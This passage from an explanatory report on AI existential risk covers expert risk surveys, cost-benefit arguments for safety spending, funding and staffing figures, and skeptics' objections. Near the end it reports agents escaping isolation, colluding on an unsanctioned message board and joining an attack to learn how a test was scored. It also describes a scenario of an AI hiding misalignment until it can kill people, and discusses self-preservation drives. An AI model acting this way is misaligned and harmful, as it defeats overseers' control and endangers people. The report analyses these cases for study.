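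These figures are not comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because they include a plague that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, but exclude a permanent loss of control that killed few. The panel clearly shows how much the pace of AI matters, since the same experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high when they assumed rapid progress. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a very large one.

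Wording can cause problems even for a careful panel. The institute first reported one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Leaders in AI safety are much more worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk in 2026. They gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question included every cause, not just AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future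 bad. People who think existential risk is worth devoting their careers to are likely to give high figures, so the survey doesn't show what AI experts in general think.

Some individuals give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

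### Tool or agent

Seniority and employer explain little of the disagreement. In the AI Impacts survey, 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 58% of all respondents. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median answers to the extinction questions. Expectations about AI seem to matter more. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

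Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the main objections that AI experts had raised to the standard arguments for the risk in 42 interviews. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than ordinary human-level ability.

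| Statement (shortened) | All: share agreeing | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
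| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

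Some respondents must have held views that look contradictory. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks but considered AGI too distant to worry about. These views can be consistent, since a person may think the press exaggerates a danger that professionals should still guard against, or may have in mind catastrophes that do not require AGI. "Should be concerned" also does not specify how much concern, so the 77% may include people who think a little is enough.

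Field found that the answers fell into two groups. People who saw future AIs as tools without goals tended to think that the risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. People with this outlook, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", wanted AGI sooner. Those with the other outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned.

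The split makes sense, because the argument for loss of control depends on AI pursuing goals against human wishes. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals can, rightly or wrongly, reject the argument without estimating anything else. But Field linked statements rather than people, connecting two statements wherever the answers to them had a correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation that weak means many respondents could still have mixed views. The survey is better evidence for two sets of beliefs, each often held together, than for two camps of experts.

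### Does learning the arguments create concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the reasoning that leads proponents to expect AI systems to resist being switched off, whatever their final goals. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The paper's table, which is the better source, shows that 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 37% knew at least a little about it. For comparison, 33% had little or no knowledge of the alignment problem, and nobody was unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms.

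The respondents least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, better teaching would change many experts' minds.

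The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Roughly 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of that group is about four people.

The sample may have created much of the link. The averages in the table suggest that it included only seven safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. People who join a safety fellowship usually worry about AI already, and they need safety vocabulary for their work. If those seven averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale of 0 to 4, the gap between them and the other respondents would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

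In the much larger AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about a danger because it already worries them. On the general question about outcomes, though, both groups gave a median of 5%.

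Many of Field's respondents had also evidently come across the idea of "instrumental convergence", or worked it out for themselves, without knowing the term. Although 63% knew little or nothing of the term, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what it describes.

An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. Two passages warned about AI, one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the other a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third, by Bill Joy, warned mainly about other technologies, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to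 rule out chance.

Field reads this as a sign that people's worldviews resist new arguments, but it could equally mean that the experiment was too weak. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per passage, and each had read for less than five minutes. A fair test of whether learning more makes people more worried would assign skeptical researchers at random to a proper course on the subject and question them again months later.

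### Who is an expert on this?

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and where they fail, which helps them judge what future systems will be able to do. But Grace and colleagues warn that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI, not forecasting, and may know little about the other forces that will shape AI's effects. The researchers' answers to many questions also vary so widely that few can be close to the truth.

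The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also disagreed widely in 2025 about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. These forecasts are about AI's abilities rather than its danger, but if risk rises with the pace of progress, as the panel's experts believe, people who expect faster progress will tend to give higher estimates of risk.

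Safety researchers know the arguments best, and many have spent years looking for flaws in them. They are also the group most affected by selection, since few people devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary. The same problem arises with theologians. Most believe in God, which is weak evidence that God exists, but they still belong in a discussion of the arguments.

Superforecasters have no professional stake in AI and no special knowledge of it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 participants estimated long-term risks to humanity. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. If the superforecasters' good record on ordinary questions carried over to this one, their estimate would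 deserve the most trust.

So far neither side has a better forecasting record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes to learn from the questions that come due by 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. Even then, people who are good at predicting elections or benchmark scores may not be much better at predicting an event that has never happened.

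No single profession has expertise in every step of the argument. Carlsmith's early steps concern what AI systems will be able to do and how hard they are to align, which machine-learning and safety researchers know most about. The later steps depend on whether companies deploy dangerous systems, whether governments react to warnings, and whether people can contain a system that resists them. Historians, political scientists and security specialists have relevant knowledge here, but the big surveys have mostly recruited AI researchers. The institute's panellists disagreed on one of these social questions, how governments would respond to smaller disasters.

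### What a layperson can infer

In surveys, between 38% and 51% of AI authors gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the popular claim that only cranks and outsiders worry is false. Most of those surveyed also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so the other popular claim, that experts expect catastrophe, is false too.

Median estimates of the risk range from 0.38% to 25% across groups, partly because the questions differed, and opinions vary even more within each group. An average of all the estimates would look precise but depend mostly on how many people of each kind took part. These results give a layperson better grounds for distrusting extreme confidence than for settling on a number. To be sure that the risk is below one in 10,000, you would have to believe that the typical member of every group was too worried, including the superforecasters,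 whose median was about one in 260. You could be sure of doom only if you thought nearly all the participants were far too calm.

Disagreement among AI experts also means less than it would in a field with an established way of resolving it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has no genuine process for reaching consensus. Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly to examine the evidence and seek agreement through argument instead of votes. Where they can't agree, they report the uncertainty on a standard scale and record the dissent. A survey only collects existing opinions, and most researchers in the AI Impacts survey had not thought about the subject in depth. The United Nations has created an independent scientific panel on AI, but Bommasani considered its exact role unclear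 and its future uncertain after President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025.

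## Does spending on the risk match the stakes?

Philanthropists gave a few hundred million dollars to AI safety in 2025, while four technology companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects, largely data centres for AI. Whether this gap amounts to neglect depends on how far extra funding would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

### A small chance of a very large loss

An unlikely danger can deserve a large budget if the potential loss is large enough. Households, for example, insure against fires they don't expect to have. The same reasoning applies to AI, but comparing a loss of life with a cost in dollars requires putting a price on safety.

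US government agencies value reductions in deadly risks using the value of a statistical life, the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. Agencies typically use a value of about $10 million.

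Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. Among the 340 million Americans alive today, it would save 34,000 lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. That leaves out people in other countries and the future generations whom some philosophers would also count. But the estimate rises or falls in proportion to the assumed reduction in risk.

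| Cut in the chance that everyone dies | Expected American lives saved | Value at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (1 in 1,000) | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001 points (1 in 100,000) | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| 0.0001 points (1 in 1 million) | 340 | $3.4 billion |
| None | 0 | $0 |

The overall level of risk matters here only because it limits how much risk a programme can remove. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% rules out the top two rows, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% rules out none. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can still disagree a thousandfold about how much $1 billion would reduce it. No experiment can settle their disagreement, because a reduction of one in ten thousand would be too small to detect. Some philosophers also object to basing decisions on tiny probabilities of huge losses.

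The method has limits even for people who accept it. Pricing all 340 million lives at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of American economic output. Nobody could pay that. The $10 million figure comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks, so it makes sense only for small changes in risk.

### Jones's estimate of the right budget

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turned this reasoning into a model. An average person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger strikes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline version, and anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of a normal life. The chance of extinction depends on spending, *x*, as follows:

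δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so the person spends until another dollar would do as much good if it went to ordinary consumption.

In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk without spending is 1%, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. Jones also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3% of GDP.

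Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of them and zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

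The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at a GDP of $85,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model's units appear to be inconsistent, with the value of life measured in years of consumption but spending measured as a share of a ten-year total. If both were measured in years, the baseline assumptions would justify spending nothing, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

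Jones's percentages are therefore a poor guide for setting a budget, but the error does not refute the case for spending. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, which is a very pessimistic assumption. Spending 1% of GDP a year, the minimum that Jones usually recommends, would cost about $3.1 trillion over a decade. If each life is valued at $10 million, that would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. Anyone who finds that reduction plausible can accept Jones's recommendation without relying on the model.

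Jones supports the large numbers with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the pandemic was relatively short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that people stayed at home to protect themselves from a disease that was already killing others around them, and nobody can lower their own risk from AI that way.

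### A case for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

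With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount that by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end. The package is still worth $646 billion, or $517 billion if they count only Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, they put the benefits at more than 20 times the costs.

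Almost all their assumptions work against their conclusion, except the important one, that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of those worlds, which is a reasonable estimate but only a judgement.

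Shulman and Thornley also allow only up to $10 billion of the package for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the itemised cost. Most of the rest goes to pandemics, so the package could pass the test even if the AI work achieved nothing. By the same cautious method, the AI spending alone would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

They avoid basing the argument on the interests of future generations because they think voters would reject the sacrifices that a policy based on those interests could require. But a policy that passes a cost-benefit test may still go unfunded, even when voters like it.

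### The asteroid comparison

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) tests Jones's reasoning against asteroid strikes, a danger that governments already spend money on. A strike could destroy a city or, much less probably, civilisation. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

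Chevalier puts the American cost at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the work halved the risk. Over ten years, that cuts the chance of an asteroid devastating the United States by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation. The government paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Chevalier takes from Jones. If more money would have reduced the risk equally well, the government should have kept spending.

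The estimate is rough. It treats a strike on one city as though it would kill everyone in the country. Excluding such strikes raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, still far below the benchmark. A more serious problem is that further spending might not have worked as well. If NASA did the cheapest and most useful work first, the figure of $0.75 million per life could reflect those early gains rather than neglect. Chevalier acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life, but still thinks spending is probably too low.

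The budget is small despite public support. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. Polls on AI show the same pattern of broad approval and little political pressure. Chevalier suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether spending on a rare danger is adequate, especially for AI, where the probability is so uncertain.

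Countries can also benefit from safety that others pay for. Deflecting an asteroid protects people everywhere, yet the United States and Europe pay nearly all of the cost. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because if one country accepts costly limits on development, another may take the chance to move ahead, which could cancel some of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley's calculation suggests that sharing the cost could help. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their test for the United States alone, but would pass for a group of countries that split the bill.

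### How much money there is

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of those grants cover several years, so the work done in 2026 will cost less than that.

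Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the broadest estimates of philanthropic spending, covering 13 funders as of 1 November. The estimates total about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. A few grants are counted twice because some funders give through others, and many of the numbers are guesses. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its grants for AI resilience. That programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so some of the money may have little to do with existential risk.

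*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a narrower definition, "strict" AI safety, and counts a much smaller total of $220 million for 2025. The capital spending figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

| What the figure covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PierreChuzeville: philanthropy for strictly defined AI safety | $220 million | No figure |
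| Coefficient Giving: its own commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Manifund: AI safety giving by 13 funders | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Tom's Hardware: capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | About $410 billion | $725 billion expected |

On Manifund's broad definition, the four companies' capital spending was more than 700 times as large as philanthropic giving in 2025, and should be about 390 times as large in 2026. Safety funding is growing faster than investment, though from a tiny base. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 total, so the field could shrink drastically if its two main donors changed their minds.

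These figures include almost no government spending. The available government numbers are for individual programmes, such as the $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation that Shulman and Thornley mention. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute runs an Alignment Project worth more than £27 million, but companies and charities supply part of the money. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained funding for planetary defence in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

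### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It puts the 2022 total at about 400. The author looked at organisations' team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. The guesses for government bodies include 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

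The count is probably too low. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which surprised some readers. One reader noticed that the author had repeatedly revised past totals upwards, and suggested that the current technical total might need to rise by 50–100%. Even then, there would be at most about 1,200 technical researchers.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared AI companies' investment in safety staff to a "rounding error". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

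About 200 of the 373 people Olson counted worked at OpenAI, where the other estimate was only 25, including policy staff. The company may have hired in the six months between the two estimates, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work. For example, someone who stops a chatbot from giving medical misinformation works on safety in the everyday sense, but may not reduce existential risk.

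### Does the gap prove neglect?

Comparing charitable grants with data-centre construction understates spending on safety, because the grants exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams. But even if each of Olson's 373 people cost $1 million a year, adding that to the philanthropic total for 2025 would leave capital spending more than 400 times as large. The computing power that companies use for safety research could add more, but they do not publish comparable figures for it.

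A large gap could still be sensible. A smoke alarm costs a tiny fraction of the price of a house, and spending a tenth of the house's price on alarms would not make it much safer. Data centres are expensive because they contain huge numbers of chips, most of which serve paying customers.

Counting only American lives, the $1.85 billion that philanthropists are expected to spend in 2026 would be worth it if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by about one in 1.8 million. Anyone who thinks safety research has even modest odds of helping should consider that money well spent. But this is an average over all the grants, and the best projects may already have funding.

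Some evidence suggests that the next dollar would do less. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on expanding its impact. PierreChuzeville modeled what might happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders begin giving on a large scale. In the main scenario, annual funding reaches $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of it. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the $0.92 billion estimate may be too low. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than that in 2026, though under a broader definition and partly for later years.

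Money can also reduce a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving is paying for higher salaries, more computing power and new organisations. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Such investments take time to produce results. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, the field cannot use all the available money until 2033, which would be too late if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. This delay is a reason to spend on training and hiring early, before the projects are ready.

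Funders also still have projects left to support. Manifund reports that a small 2026 funding round run by grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the $1 million available went to only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's approval does not show that a project would reduce the risk. Still, these results suggest that small projects lacked money while the largest funder lacked staff.

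Companies also have business reasons to pay for safety. Customers want AI that follows instructions, and Fortune (2024) reported that safety work helps companies recruit. If companies will fund the necessary research anyway, philanthropists can achieve little by funding more of it.

The market rewards some kinds of safety much more than others. Customers will notice a model that ignores instructions today, but not one that would behave well until it had the power to resist correction. A company that releases such a model also keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Economists expect too little spending on protection when most of the benefit goes to others. Jones describes the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to continue whatever the others do, though all might be better off slowing down. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety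 research.

Companies' track records support this worry. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, but disbanded it in less than a year and, according to Fortune, never gave it the resources it had promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, partly for its technical research and relatively open reporting. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its standards may be stricter than a neutral judge's, but if commercial pressure alone produced enough safety work, the differences between companies would be hard to explain.

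Some of the work counted in safety budgets may speed up AI development. Methods that make models follow instructions also make them more useful, which brings in customers and money for larger models. If faster progress leaves less time to prepare, some safety spending could increase the risk. This concern applies most to research that improves products, and less to independent testing or efforts to help governments inspect AI systems. On this view, doubling the safety budget could make things worse if the money went mainly to work that companies would have paid for themselves.

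## What reasons do doubters give, and how well do they hold up?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and why. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of those asked, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their answers by theme, and another checked the sorting. An answer could count under several themes.

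| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems deserve priority | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is incapable of such harm, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

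The 23.4% who rejected extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of the sample. The true number of doubters is probably higher, since some may have given another reason or even agreed with the statement. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, 13% of respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and about 30% put it between 0% and 4%.

Many people ranked climate change above AI risk, but someone can rank other problems higher without thinking the risk from AI is small. That objection is about priorities, and so is the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no empirical support for the claim about distraction. The other objections are about whether the danger is real.

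Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Someone may dislike an idea first and look for a reason afterwards, and refuting that reason would then not change their mind. But scientists and philosophers defend more developed versions of the same objections, and these can be right or wrong regardless of why someone first accepted them.

### A tool without goals

Several respondents wrote that a computer has no consciousness or emotions, and therefore no reason to take over. A better version of the objection is that AI could do difficult work without having plans of its own. A language model turns input text into output text, and does nothing when nobody is using it. A company could combine many such systems, giving each a narrow job and a fixed budget. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). More than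 a third of Field's respondents expected future AIs to be tools of this kind.

The reply doesn't depend on machines having feelings. A chess program feels nothing about winning, but it blocks its opponent's plans, and assuming that it wants to win is a good way to predict its moves. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in this goal-directed way. One reason to expect this is that hard tasks call for it. A system that runs a software project for a week has to notice obstacles and find ways around them. Customers will pay more for such a system than for one that stops and asks for help each time, so companies have a strong reason to build agents as well as narrow tools, even if narrow tools would be safer.

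The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against the idea that AI does only what people tell it to do. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. This counts as a goal in the relevant sense because the agents overcame obstacles to reach it, but it was short-term, closely tied to their task, and very different from wanting lasting power over people.

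### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker grants that a machine can have goals, but sees no reason why it should seek power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and does not supply the end itself. He thinks humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because they evolved by competing with one another, whereas engineers design AI and need not give it that desire. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quotes him mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

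On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate on the subject. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks formal debates reward clever insults and reduce complex issues to two sides. He also repeated his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in October, and Pinker published a much longer essay on the subject in November.

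In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) opens with the end of the world as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, then cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expanding factories and solar panels, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

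The AI in this story kills people because they are in its way, not because it wants to dominate them, much as a builder kills frogs by draining a pond. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which commenters on the Aaronson–Pinker debate complained that Pinker had overlooked.

If intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, as Pinker says, it does not bring a wish to obey or spare people either. The outcome then depends on which goals an AI picks up in training, and developers cannot yet choose those precisely. Pinker argued in 2018 that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely understand what people meant by their instructions. It probably would, but the danger is that it could still pursue a different goal it had learned, just as people often ignore requests they understand.

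Instrumental convergence proves less than some proponents suggest. Thorstad doubts that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale, because power may be useful for many goals without being worth the trouble of seizing. An agent told to book a flight gains nothing by controlling a power grid, but one trying to maximise a company's profits for as long as possible might. The risk therefore depends a good deal on whether training produces open-ended, long-term goals or modest, limited ones, which today's evidence doesn't settle.

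Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether "smarter than humans" means anything definite. Pinker regards every mind as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He argues that a mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so no amount of thinking would make it omniscient. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that an everyday comparison is enough. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He adds that AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as abilities correlate in people, other primates and rats.

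Alexander's most damaging evidence is Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022, AI models could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. A year later he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

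Pinker was wrong about how far AI would advance, but his point about experiments still holds. A computer can check a proof without any physical experiment, but designing a new weapon or running a factory requires results from the physical world. Great intelligence also doesn't always bring great power. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* describes an email discussion with Pinker that followed Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. If each extra bit of intelligence achieves less than the last, a machine far smarter than people might be only slightly more powerful. But that limit would apply to one machine working alone, and a company can run many thousands of copies of a model at once.

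### Physical limits and chances to intervene

A hostile AI would also need the means to kill people. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider how one species drives another to extinction, whether by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI can do none of these on its own.

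People supply AI with electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve them, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without humans only after somebody had automated the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. It could kill on a huge scale only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints", because people would see each one coming and could refuse to take it. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on Pinker's exchange with Alexander, Pinker similarly regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse.

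But a system that depends on people has a reason to cooperate only while it needs them. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI behaves well until it has its own factories.

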